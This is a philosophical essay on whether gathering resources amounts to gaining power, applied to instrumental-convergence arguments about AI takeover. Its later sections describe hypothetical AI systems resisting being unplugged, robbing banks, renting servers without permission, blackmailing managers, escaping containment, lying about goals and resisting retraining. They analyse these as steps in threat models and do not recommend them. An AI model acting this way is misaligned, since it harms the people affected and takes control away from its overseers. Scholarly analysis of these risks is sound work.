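# Resource acquisition as a stand-in for power in arguments about AI

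## Power, its exercise and its means

Many arguments that advanced AI could end in catastrophe include a step about resources. A resource is anything an agent can hold or control and use towards its ends, such as money, computing, copies of itself or influence over people. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources. According to these arguments, a capable AI system would therefore tend to gather them whatever its goals, and would gain power by doing so, perhaps at humanity's expense.

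Philosophers and political scientists were arguing about whether having resources amounts to having power decades before the current worry about AI, though they were discussing states and ruling elites. Several of them think that equating the two confuses being able to do something with having the things one would use to do it. A similar question arises about whether an AI system that acquires money, computing and copies of itself has thereby acquired power.

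### Having power without using it

Power here means an agent's ability to bring about or prevent outcomes. Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power*, adopts John Locke's idea that having power means being "able to make, or able to receive, any change", and adds the ability to resist change, because keeping things as they are can take power too.

Power, understood as an ability, is a disposition, a property that consists in what would happen if certain conditions held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual examples of dispositions, fragility and solubility. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, Menge (2018), in *The role of power in social explanation*, takes it as beyond doubt that someone can have power without exercising it, and Lukes calls power a potentiality that may never become actual. A judge who can pass a death sentence has more power than one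 who cannot, even if the occasion to pass one never comes.

People differ from wine glasses in usually having a choice. A person for whom every outward condition is in place may still decline to act, which is why the philosopher Anthony Kenny, whom Lukes follows here, speaks of "two-way powers". (Not every human power is of this sort. Someone who knows French cannot help understanding a French sentence spoken nearby.)

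An agent can also have power it does not want. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, notes that Victorian marriage law gave John Stuart Mill a power over his wife that he deplored. Mill could refuse to use it, but he could not get rid of it unless the law changed, because the power consisted in what would have happened had he wished to get his way. Abizadeh also describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. The political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding would distinguish power from the luck of those who benefit without acting. Abizadeh replies that the godfather's idleness is a sign of how much power he has.

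### Kenny's two reductions

If power is an ability, it is distinct both from its exercise and from whatever makes it possible. Kenny drew both distinctions in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) and explains them again in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain* (2013), using the example of a car's ability to slow down. The car is the possessor of the ability, and it exercises the ability when it slows at a touch of the pedal. Kenny calls the brake mechanism the vehicle of the ability, meaning the part or feature that enables the possessor to exercise it. The brakes are a physical part that a mechanic can remove, whereas the ability to slow down, in Kenny's words, "has neither length nor breadth nor location".

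Philosophers have often tried to do without one distinction or the other. David Hume called the distinction between a power and its exercise frivolous and so, on Kenny's reading, reduced powers to their exercises. Taken strictly, that would mean the glass in the cupboard is not fragile. René Descartes identified the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties, and so reduced powers to their vehicles. Kenny sees the same two reductions in the philosophy of mind, where behaviourists identify the mind with what people do and materialists identify it with the brain. Many materialists would reject Kenny's account of their view, but the distinction between a car's brakes and its ability to slow down does not depend on that account.

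Lukes applies Kenny's two errors to social science, calling them the "exercise fallacy" and the "vehicle fallacy". He finds the exercise fallacy among political scientists such as Robert Dahl, who studied New Haven in the 1950s by asking whose preferences prevailed when the city decided on urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. Different groups won on different issues, and Dahl concluded that the city had no ruling elite. Lukes objects that counting victories can mislead about who has power, because the count leaves out a group's ability to keep an issue from coming up for decision.

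The vehicle fallacy is equating power with the means an agent would use to exercise it. Some sociologists equate power with wealth and status, and some military analysts equate it with forces and weapons. Lukes objects that "having the means of power is not the same as being powerful", and he cites the United States in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq to show that military superiority is not power. He concedes that counting resources "can be a clue" to who has power, just as observing the exercise of power can give evidence of it.

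The Vietnam example is good, but it shows less than it seems to. American forces could do a great deal in Vietnam, including destroy things, but the United States lacked the power to secure the political outcome it wanted. The case therefore shows that resources ample for one outcome may be useless for another, and leaves open whether they gave the United States power of some other kind. The inference is also slightly awkward, because concluding from a defeat that the loser lacked power means judging power by its exercise, which Lukes has just warned against. The conclusion holds up here because the United States tried hard for years, and failure after long effort is much stronger evidence about an agent's abilities than inaction is.

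The distinction between resources and abilities matters more for social power than for cars. A car's brakes work whatever anyone thinks of the car, but most of what people and institutions hold, including money and weapons, works only through other people. Menge, who calls resources the causal bases of abilities and not the abilities themselves, gives the example of a boss who can fire her employees only because the personnel department will stop their pay, the guards will bar the door and the IT department will cut off their access. If these departments and guards cooperate only because they are fond of her, and she becomes less lovable, she keeps her job title but loses the ability to fire anyone. An AI system with a million dollars in a frozen bank account would be in much the same position.

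According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Iris Marion Young objected to treating power as "a kind of stuff" that people own in larger or smaller amounts, because she saw it as a relation between them. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, denies that there is a fallacy here, provided that one measures resources relationally, for instance by measuring the power of money by its distribution.

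### Power to do things and power over others

Political theorists distinguish "power to", such as a system's ability to design a new drug, from "power over", such as its ability to make a government back down. Max Weber and Robert Dahl were both concerned with power over others. Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance, and Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Hanna Pitkin took a wider view, noting that the word "power" comes from Latin and French verbs meaning "to be able".

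Lukes uses Spinoza's Latin terms for the same contrast. *Potentia* is the power of things to exist and act, and *potestas* is having someone else in one's power. In the first edition of his book, in 1974, he resisted defining power as "power to" because he thought this hides the conflict that makes power worth studying. By 2005 he had come to treat power over others as one kind of power to do things, namely the ability to constrain other people's choices and so secure their compliance. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, thinks the matter should be settled in favour of this view, since a power over someone that did not enable its holder to do, obtain or hinder anything would not be a power.

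Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that power to do things is itself a matter of social relations, so "power to" and "power over" are two aspects of a single concept. Peter Morriss, who treats power as ability, replies in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* that people's dependence on each other is an important fact about society but not part of the concept of power. Morriss seems right. If a person needs help from others to build a house, their ability depends on those people, but it is still an ability to build a house.

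The distinction between power to do things and power over people matters for AI because the feared outcome is the disempowerment of humanity, and a resource may greatly increase what a system can do without making anyone comply with it. More computing might let a system prove theorems faster without making it any harder to switch off. The two kinds of power are still connected. A system able to wreck a country's electricity grid could do enormous harm without anybody obeying it, and the threat of doing so might then secure obedience.

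### Ability and ableness

Morriss also distinguishes ability, which is what an agent could do in suitable conditions, from ableness, which is what it can do in its actual conditions. Lukes gives the example of a voter who can decide an outcome only because of how everyone else's preferences happen to fall, and who may lose that ableness if those preferences change. Similarly, an AI system that knows how to set up copies of itself on rented servers, but has no account with any provider and no way to pay, has the ability to copy itself but not the ableness. It would gain the ableness if it had a working credit card number.

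The terms are ugly, and Lukes replaces them with "context-transcending" and "context-bound" ability, but the distinction has lasted. Even Dowding, who rejects the vehicle fallacy, calls it important. Lukes adds that an agent's context-bound ability is greatest where the agent meets the least resistance, while its context-transcending ability is greater the more resistance it could overcome.

Acquired resources often supply ableness and little else. A credit card helps a system only until its owner cancels it. If the system would then be back where it started, it has gained little that would survive opposition. A large reserve spread over many accounts and several countries, however, would let the system carry on after losing part of it. Neither is much help to a system that does not know what to do with it. Turning a resource into an actual ability, called conversion, takes skill and favourable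 circumstances.

### Why an AI system would gather resources

These ideas are connected to AI by the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals (goals they value for their own sake) have reason to pursue the same means. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists the means that writers since Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have usually proposed, including staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, gaining resources and information, improving one's cognition and keeping options open. Tarsney suggests that many if not all of these are forms of power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues treat power itself as the convergent means and formalise it as "the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals".

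In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in the usual statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. The first is that certain means would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those means. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Whether an agent will pursue what would be useful to it is a separate question from whether resources give it power. A system might hoard computing resources and gain no power, while another might not take power that it could easily get.

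### Three claims about resources

The claim that an AI system gains power by gathering resources could mean that resources are power, that they give power, or that they are evidence of it.

Thorstad comes close to claiming that resources are power when he mentions "money and other forms of power" in passing, though his argument doesn't depend on the phrase. Thomas Hobbes had long before defined a person's power as their "present means" to obtain some future good, which seems to equate power with the means. If this is a mistake, it is the vehicle fallacy, and one clear case of an agent who has the resource but lacks the ability would be enough to show it, without any experiment. The frozen bank account looks like such a case, though a defender of Hobbes could reply that money no one will accept is no longer a resource.

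Tarsney's wording is more cautious. He describes resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals, which is a causal claim. The frozen account does not refute it, because something that generally increases power can fail to do so in a particular case. But a forecast also requires an estimate of how much power a given amount of money or computing brings, which depends on the agent's skills and the resistance it faces. An argument that ends in catastrophe requires a large increase in power, so it is not enough to show that resources bring some.

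Lukes's remark about a clue commits him only to the claim that resources are evidence of power, and evidence need not be a cause. If an AI system steals a million dollars from a well-guarded exchange, the theft shows that it can get past the guards, even if the police recover the money within the hour. The system had that skill before it had the money and does not need the money to keep it. Resources can also add to power without being good evidence of it. A government that fears a stronger neighbour may build up its army, so a large army can accompany a weak position even though each new division makes the government better able to defend itself. Anyone who measures resources as a proxy for power need not claim that resources are power, only that the two go together for the agent in question. A pattern that holds among states or rich people may fail for an AI system with different skills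 in different surroundings.

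## Whether it is a mistake to identify power with resources

Peter Morriss argued against identifying power with resources in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), using Kenny's idea of a vehicle. The political scientist Keith Dowding has been responding to him since 2003. They agree about most of the facts, including that money does not always get its owner what they want, but disagree about whether someone who measures power by measuring resources is mistaken about what power is.

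### Whisky and alcohol

Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, so alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate. Morriss thinks it is a mistake to identify the alcohol with the power, because the effect also depends on the drinker. The same amount of alcohol may make a slight person unsteady on an empty stomach and have no visible effect on a heavy person after dinner.

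Dowding replies that the drinker's weight and dinner are only conditions that determine how much power the alcohol has in a given case, not part of the power itself. Every disposition needs such conditions. In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, Dowding notes that people who call an ordinary object fragile have in mind the temperatures at which they handle it, and that a scientific definition would make fragility relative to temperature. He also considers a god who sometimes interferes with how things behave. If the god always intervenes on wet Tuesdays, the conditions include whether it is a wet Tuesday, and if the interventions follow no pattern, they have a probability.

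He is right about dispositions, but this does not quite show that the alcohol is the power. Once the conditions are specified, the power to intoxicate looks more like a table than a quantity, with an entry for each kind of drinker in each state. The alcohol content is a single figure, and working out any entry from it also requires enough knowledge of physiology.

Dowding also argues that an explanation must cite the underlying properties of things, not the meaning of a word. To explain why the guests fell asleep, for example, one should talk about alcohol. Morriss partly agrees. According to Menge, he holds that we learn from opium's "dormitive power" that opium sends people to sleep, but not how, and he concludes that power is not a crucial term in explaining social events. Menge thinks this goes too far, since people reasonably explain why a glass broke by its fragility. Still, all three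 would have social scientists study what underlies an ability.

Resources can help explain power without being the same thing as power, and their usefulness in explanations may even count against the identity. It is informative to say that a shareholder could stop a merger because she held 30 per cent of the votes. It is hard to see how this could be informative if holding the votes simply were the ability to stop the merger. A defender of the identity could answer that water and H2O are the same thing, yet it took work to discover this. Some metaphysicians do identify dispositions with the properties that underlie them.

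This answer is less attractive for social power, because the same ability can rest on very different things. A shareholder might stop the merger with votes, a regulator with a legal order and a journalist with a leaked document. Someone who identifies power with its vehicle has to say that the three have different properties, and then needs another way to say that each of them can stop the merger.

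The whisky example is also an easy case, because whisky does not choose whom to intoxicate and drinkers do not usually study how to resist it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents, so whisky has dispositions but no abilities. People who want the same thing study each other, and what one of them can do with a resource depends on what the others have.

### An auction with two bidders

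Dowding's main argument, which builds on this dependence, is that the vehicle fallacy disappears once one measures resources relationally. For example, two bidders, A and B, want the same item in an auction. Each will spend everything they have to get it, and the higher bid wins.

| A's money | B's money | Who gets the item |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | A |
| 100 | 80 | A |
| 10 | 12 | B |

At the start A has 10, B has 8, and A can get the item. Multiplying both sums by ten gives A ten times as much money but no more power over the outcome. If instead only B's money rises, to 12, A loses that power while still having 10. Anyone who measures A's power by A's money alone will therefore see a gain in the first case, where there is none, and miss the loss in the second. Dowding would avoid both errors by looking at the difference between A's money and B's, which is 2 at the start, 20 in the first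 case and minus 2 in the second. In each case, whoever has more money gets the item.

That result depends, though, on B being A's only obstacle. Suppose the seller refuses any bid below 50. If A has 10 and B has 8, neither can buy anything, but if A has 100 and B has 80, A can, so multiplying everybody's money by ten increases A's power. Relative holdings matter when the obstacle is a rival and absolute holdings when it is a fixed requirement, and many real aims involve both. A company that wants to train a large AI model needs a certain amount of computing power however little its competitors have, but whether it can train the best one also depends on how much they have.

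Preferences also complicate the link between resources and power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) quotes Dowding's definition of an actor's power as the probability of getting what it wants if it acts, taken over all possible worlds that differ from this one only in what other actors prefer. If A has 10 to bid and B has 8, A wins in all of those worlds. If B has 12, A still wins in the worlds where B does not much care for the item. If B's highest bid were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12, A would win five times in six, and that fraction would be A's power on this definition. It stays the same whether or not B turns out to want the item, so if B does not bid, A has been lucky but has not become more powerful.

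The definition does not mention resources. Resources matter because, once everyone's preferences are allowed to vary, only the bidders' holdings and the rules of the auction remain to determine the result. This is a good reason to say that A's power depends on resources, including B's, but under the definition power is still an ability.

The calculation is harder if a third bidder, C, arrives with 5. A still has more money than either of the others, but B and C have 13 between them, and A loses if the rules let them pool their money and they trust each other enough to do it. Dowding concludes from this that strategy belongs to the "very essence" of the concept of power. He gives great weight to the collective action problem, the difficulty that people with a common interest have in acting together when each would prefer to leave the effort to the others. In almost every country the least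 wealthy 99.9 per cent of people own more between them than the richest 0.1 per cent, but they cannot spend it as one bidder.

Procedure can matter as much as resources. Dowding cites studies of state supreme courts in the United States, where every judge has one vote, so counting votes would rate the judges as equally powerful. But when they vote in order of seniority, decisions match the first voters' positions more often than when they vote in reverse or random order.

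The relational measure now includes A's money, everyone else's money, the seller's minimum, the order of play, the rules on pooling and how far B and C trust each other. Someone who knew all of this would know what A can do, and it would be unreasonable to accuse them of a fallacy. But A's money is the only item on the list that A holds. Dowding avoids the vehicle fallacy by measuring much more than A's resources, so his defence does not apply to someone who measures only A's money.

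### What a count of resources leaves out

In the auction, a unit of money has the same effect whoever holds it. The economist Amartya Sen objected to that assumption in theories of equality. A bicycle gives mobility to someone who can ride it and almost none to someone who cannot, and a person with a serious disability may need far more money than other people to get about. Two people with equal resources can therefore have very unequal abilities to live as they want to. Sen calls these abilities capabilities, and people differ in how they convert resources into them.

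Dowding does not reject this. He holds that capabilities reduce to individual power, and he uses "resources" so broadly that Sen's theory is close to its supposed rival, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's proposal that justice requires equality of resources. If knowing how to ride is a resource, a cyclist and a non-cyclist with identical bicycles do not have equal resources.

Nothing is wrong with using the word that way, but it changes what the resource theory says. Once the skill that turns a bicycle into mobility counts as a resource, a list of someone's resources will predict their mobility better. In an interview with Zan Boag for *New Philosopher* magazine, Dowding gives a list that shows how broad the term can become. He takes information, authority and the means of changing people's incentives from the game theorist John Harsanyi, and adds reputation. His example of reputation is a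 child who never gives way to a bully, however often the bully hits them, until the bully gives up. The child may own nothing useful in a fight, but is protected because the bully expects the next fight to be as tiresome as the last.

Menge also questions whether resources could ever support a general account of power. He is looking for what he calls a stable causal capacity, something that lets an agent affect other people's actions in a wide range of cases, regardless of the details of each. But which resources work depends on the aim. Menge cites the political scientist David Baldwin, who noted that what a country needs to deter a nuclear attack is likely to differ greatly from what it needs to influence another country's trade policy. Menge thinks the deeper problem is that having a resource is itself a social ability. Someone can use even a material resource only if others leave it alone,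 and many resources are usable only with the help of an organisation. Abizadeh makes the same point about lifting a boulder, which you can do in any society only if nobody is disposed to stop you, for example because they own it.

In the auction, A can win with 10 against B's 8 only because the auctioneer accepts A's money, the porters hand over the item and B does not simply walk off with it. A relational measure of the bidders' money does not capture any of these conditions.

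But Menge's standard is very demanding, and he finds that physical force and the acceptance of authority fail it too. A robber with a gun can get a wallet, but forcing someone to sign over a house does not make the robber its owner unless other people treat the deed as valid. Menge's argument therefore gives no reason to think resources are a worse basis for a theory of power than the alternatives he considers. He argues against general theories, but leaves room for "mid-range" theories that hold within a particular society and period. For example, in a well-run auction house, a theory that predicts the winner from the bidders' budgets would do very well.

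Dowding partly answers the worry that resources only work in their own field. He told Boag that people who gather money tend to gather political influence and followers as well. If so, a count of one resource gives some information about the others. But this claim is about human societies and would have to be checked again for any other kind of agent. For states, *The journey of power in international theory*, which traces how scholars of international relations have used the concept, places power in the relation between actors rather than in resources. Two countries with the same army can then differ in power because they face different neighbours, and detecting that difference would take a relational measure rather than a count of resources.

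In a 2021 article, Pansardi argues against Dowding that we need a concept of power that does not reduce to resources. She thinks the link between the two is too loose to settle questions about who is responsible for what, or how good a society is. Dowding doubts that a definition has to come first, and told Boag that physicists did not define energy and then go looking for it. In his 2021 reply to critics, he compares power to a centre of gravity, a term that we identify by what it measures, and writes that the power agents hold "is identified by their resources". He adds that engineers build useful devices even though convective heat transfer is hard to measure precisely.

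The engineering comparison supports Pansardi more than Dowding. Engineers can tell a good device from a bad one because the transfer of heat is distinct from the device's reading. If power were defined as the result of a resource count, nobody could discover that the count was wrong, and the auction would have given no reason to prefer relational counts to simple ones. Dowding seems to have the independent notion of power needed to judge a count. In another article on the concept, he says that all accounts of power share a simple underlying sense and differ over what they apply it to.

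Morriss is therefore right that power and resources are different things. People can confuse the two even when they use the words clearly, if they look at only one side's resources. Dowding is also right that the difference need not matter to someone who measures the right resources and compares them with those of the right rivals, as long as the rules hold. How much of this is necessary depends on why one is measuring power.

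### When a count is good enough

Hayward and Lukes (2012), in *Nobody to Shoot?*, summarise Morriss's view that we need a concept of power for practical, moral and evaluative purposes. People want to know what they and others can do, whom to hold responsible, and how far a society leaves its members free from other people's power and able to meet their own needs.

The distribution of wealth is a reasonable starting point for judging a society if its laws and institutions stay much the same, as when one compares a country with itself five years earlier. It is a worse guide for comparing different countries. Lukes and Haglund point to the Scandinavian countries, whose social democratic history gave them a different distribution of income and welfare from other capitalist states, and argue that institutions shape how much power the owners of capital have. Sen's objection applies here too, since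 a society could give everyone the same income while its disabled members remained unable to leave the house.

A person's resources are a poor guide to how much blame they deserve. Lukes discusses poor and racially oppressed people in older American cities who cannot get decent housing. He would hold responsible both the landlords who discriminate and the officials who could have made a difference but did nothing. A poorly paid official with the authority to enforce a housing rule may be more to blame than a billionaire in another state. Lukes adds that political responsibility also concerns who could improve matters now, and for that purpose the billionaire's money is relevant.

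Even when the rich get what they want, their resources may not be the reason. Dowding warns against the "blame fallacy" of assuming that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. British farmers were around 2 per cent of voters, but they did well under both Conservative and Labour governments after the war. Dowding attributes this to a shared interest in food production, which made the farmers lucky. He says much the same of capitalists whose governments look after them without being asked, though he grants that they may have power in reserve. Lukes and Haglund reply that politicians look after capitalists because investment decisions affect elections, so capitalists constrain governments just by making their ordinary business decisions. Knowing how much capitalists own would not by itself settle this disagreement.

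The case for measuring power by counting resources is strongest for practical questions, but even there counting sometimes fails. A bidder deciding whether to attend an auction needs to know little beyond the other bidders' budgets. A bank can lend on the strength of a customer's accounts because it has seen many similar customers with similar accounts repay their loans. But Lukes, borrowing a remark of Brian Barry's, gives the example of the CIA, which needs to know whom to bribe. It would waste its money by bribing a rich official who had no say in the decision.

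People who worry about AI systems mostly want to know what a system could do before it does it. For a new kind of agent, there is much less evidence than for familiar ones of what it can do with a given sum of money, or of whether banks and hosting companies would keep serving it once they knew what it was. A count of a system's holdings also does not set an upper limit on its power. A system that had no money of its own but could persuade wealthy people to act for it would score close to zero.

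## How arguments about AI move from resources to power

The people who first argued that AI systems would gather resources said little about power. About ten years later, writers made power central to the argument, and using that word added meanings that the earlier arguments had not needed.

### Chess robots and paperclips

Much of the debate goes back to a 2008 paper on "the basic AI drives". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, summarises the paper and warns that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it would try to stop people from unplugging it. It would also try to get more space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal.

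Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess-playing robot that needs computing power to choose its moves and could use money for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If others already have what it wants, it has a reason to get it from them through trade, or through theft or murder if those work better. It also has a reason to hurry, because whoever gets a resource first can use it for longer and keep it from rivals. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

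When Omohundro mentions power in the talk, he means an ability his systems already have. They are "sufficiently powerful" from the start, which explains how a chess robot could rob a bank. The 2013 version once shifts from a system's "sufficient power" to its "level of resources" within a sentence, but the argument doesn't depend on this shift.

Omohundro therefore makes only a causal claim, that resources help a system achieve its goals. He also allows for conversion, because he expects systems to look for better ways of using their resources and to divide them so that a little more would do equal good in every use. By that rule, a chess robot would stop robbing banks once another hour of studying openings would win it more games than another hour of robbery.

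In this argument, taking resources harms people directly. If a system takes all the iron, people have none, whether or not anyone calls the system powerful.

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012 in his instrumental convergence thesis, which put resource acquisition last on a list of five convergent means. He included it because resources, like technology, help with building things. He noted that the value of resources to an agent depends on what its technology lets it do with them. With mature technology, an agent could use matter and energy for almost any goal, and could reach each new star system with very few resources by sending self-copying space probes. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos for computers and defences. In a footnote, Bostrom added that an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips might gather resources without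 limit to keep checking that there were 32, provided that doing so had no downside for the agent.

Bostrom qualified these conclusions, saying that an agent might not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if it had no easy way to get them or make them useful, or if it had competitors of similar strength. His strongest claim, that a very wide range of goals would lead to unlimited acquisition, was about what he called a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can decide global policy alone. A singleton already has about as much power as any agent could have, and can gather resources because of that power. Bostrom brought up power only at the end, when he warned of systems that might turn their superintelligence, rather than matter or money, into extreme power and influence.

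In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used instrumental convergence to argue that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a machine superintelligence. Tarsney observes that power plays little explicit role in Omohundro's 2008 paper or Bostrom's 2012 paper, and that many later researchers proposed power itself as a convergent goal.

### Power moves to the centre

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the best-known later versions, an argument with six premises. The first three are that it will become feasible to build capable AI systems that plan, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some of these systems will seek power over humans in high-impact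 ways, that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith illustrates power-seeking with the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid. If a fault in its objectives makes it cut off one of two towns during certain storms, the result may be very harmful, but the system is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted people's attempts to take the grid away from it. He says that power is useful for reaching objectives "almost by definition", and suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers.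 He wonders whether "options-seeking" would be a less misleading term.

Carlsmith then presents Bostrom's five convergent means as ways of promoting an agent's power to achieve its objectives, and turns to money, computing, energy, skilled labour and social influence, which he says are "empirically" useful for a very wide variety of objectives. The argument has moved from power, which is useful almost by definition, to things that are useful as a matter of fact. Carlsmith acknowledges the change, saying that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim and not a conceptual one. Like Omohundro, he claims that resources give an agent power, without equating the two.

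Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking are more mixed. They include getting money or extra computing capacity, making backup copies, escaping from a contained environment, lying about one's goals, resisting retraining, weakening human institutions, taking over factories and overpowering people. Extra computing capacity is a resource, while overpowering someone is an exercise of power. A system that rents servers without permission has gained computing capacity but may be no closer to doing the other things on the list. Carlsmith grants that not all power-seeking is worrying. He notes that there is less to fear if a brilliant hacker who writes badly tries to gain power through journalism.

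Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment as an early sign of AI systems discovering that resources are useful. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding them only for hiding and finding. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith points out that the ramp was of no obvious use to the hiders, who took it because of what the seekers could do with it. This fits Dowding's view that a resource's value to one agent depends on its rivals.

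However, the experiment shows little about the step from resources to power. The agents learned to control the blocks while learning what to do with them, so they never held a resource they could not use. An AI system that acquired money would not have practised spending it millions of times against the same opponents.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes the emphasis on power further. It suggests that a system that repeatedly found that gaining power went with success at its tasks might come to want power for its own sake, and not only the forms of control its goals required. That may be so, but the system might instead come to want the resource itself. Thorstad describes an agent that learned in training to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. A system that learned to value money in the same way would hoard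 it, and people who hoard money often have less influence than their wealth would allow.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closest to merging resources with power. It defines power-seeking as an AI system's tendency "to preserve options and acquire resources" that help it achieve its goals. Strictly, this defines only the seeking, and an agent can seek power without getting any. But the survey goes on to describe a different danger, that a system might gain control over whatever could interfere with its objectives, including the people who could turn it off. A system could meet the definition for years without being able to stop anyone from turning it off.

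### The argument step by step

The argument that these writers share, with differences of detail, runs roughly as follows.

1. Most final goals are easier to reach with more resources.
2. A capable AI system that plans in pursuit of goals will recognise this, and will tend to acquire resources unless its goals or its training prevent it.
3. By acquiring resources, the system gains power.
4. There is nearly always a further use for power, so the system will go on until it has a great deal, including power over people.
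5. The power that the system gains is power that humans lose.
6. Humans therefore lose control of their future.

The word "power" first appears in step 3, and its meaning can change twice before the argument ends. Suppose an AI system that schedules deliveries for a supermarket chain rents a thousand extra servers without permission. It can now plan better routes, and could do many other things that need computing. If power means having options, the system has gained power, and step 3 is true.

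Step 4 adds power over people. Renting servers does not let the system make the drivers, the managers or the hosting company do anything, and the company can still switch it off. Renting ten thousand more would only give it ten times as much computing. To gain power over people, it would have to use that computing for something like finding a way to blackmail the managers, and anyone making the argument has to give some reason to think that it could and would.

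Step 5 requires that whatever the system gains, humanity loses. This is true of some resources, such as a server that nobody else can use while the system is using it, though people then lose only the server. It is also true of power over a disputed outcome, such as whether people can shut the system down. It is false of most power to do things. A system that finds better delivery routes takes nothing from anybody, and it may shorten the drivers' workday.

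Using "power" to mean power over people throughout the argument would avoid the shifts. Step 5 would then be plausible, but step 3 would become the claim that a system gains power over people by acquiring resources, which is often false. The conclusion is also ambiguous. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three notions of human disempowerment and argues that disempowerment in many of these senses could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

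An objection to step 3 does not show that resource acquisition is safe. Tarsney lists several reasons for thinking that a superhuman system that valued power would be dangerous. Its success might disempower humanity, which might be bad in itself. It might use its power for a final goal that is disastrous for people, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might pursue power by disastrous means, such as wiping people out to remove a threat. Only the first reason concerns humans losing power as such. The last does not require the system to end up with any power, because even a failed attempt could destroy several cities.

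### A dilemma about the word

Critics can object that "power" is ambiguous in these arguments and that either meaning causes a problem. If power is whatever is useful for most goals, then most agents have a reason to seek it almost by definition, but it does not follow that they will hoard money or computing. If power consists of holdings such as money and computing, the claim that agents seek it is substantive, but its proponents have to show that it is true.

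The first half of the dilemma is slightly unfair. The claim that some things are useful for most goals is not true by definition. It would be false if every goal needed its own special tool and nobody would swap one tool for another. Agents also don't always pursue what they have a reason to want, as Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank shows. But the general meaning does not predict hoarding. A system that wanted to keep its options open might do best to own nothing, since auditors look for missing money and are unlikely to investigate an empty account.

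The second half of the argument requires evidence that systems with many different goals would gather far more resources than their immediate tasks require, and that this would give them control over people. Carlsmith offers some evidence for the first point by comparing AI systems with humans. Some critics object that people with very different aims do not all seek power. Carlsmith replies that this is because gaining power usually takes a lot of time and effort. For most people it makes little sense to spend their lives trying to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

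He is surely right about the cheque. The example shows that people with all sorts of goals will take resources when doing so requires almost no effort or sacrifice, so what an AI system would do depends on how much it would have to spend, risk or give up. A cheque is also unusually easy to use, because a bank will turn it into money and shops will turn the money into goods, so the person who picks it up needs no particular skill. Stolen computing resources don't come with a similar network of people willing to help the thief use them.

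One can avoid this dilemma by consistently using "power" in the general sense and treating the usefulness of money and computing as a separate, factual claim. Carlsmith more or less does this. The dilemma still applies to anyone who argues that agents are nearly certain to accumulate servers because they are nearly certain to want power in the general sense.

### Robustness and resource control

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) separate three notions of power. The first, which they call resource control power, is the ability to allocate, withhold and otherwise control resources that matter to humanity. Oxygen, money and lithium count as resources, and so does the ability to direct what other agents do. The President of the United States and Goldman Sachs both have a great deal of this power. An AI system that controlled one of Jupiter's moons would not have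 it, however useful the moon was to the system. Levinstein and Rushing think this kind of power matters most for existential risk, because if a system had enough of it, humans would survive only if the system allowed it.

Their second notion, goal robust power, is being well placed to achieve one's own goal whatever happens. Two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. She has more power of this kind because her money lets her change her plan. Chess players pursue something similar when they take control of the centre long before they can see how the game will end. Someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home does not need to prepare in this way.

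What gives an agent goal robust power depends on its goal and its abilities. Money is little help to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car is a more reliable way to get to work for someone who can drive.

An agent has goal agnostic power, the third notion, if it is likely to get what it wants given an observer's uncertainty about its goal. This kind of power depends partly on what the observer knows. If we learn that a film star wants above all to be left alone, the star's goal agnostic power falls, even though the star hasn't changed.

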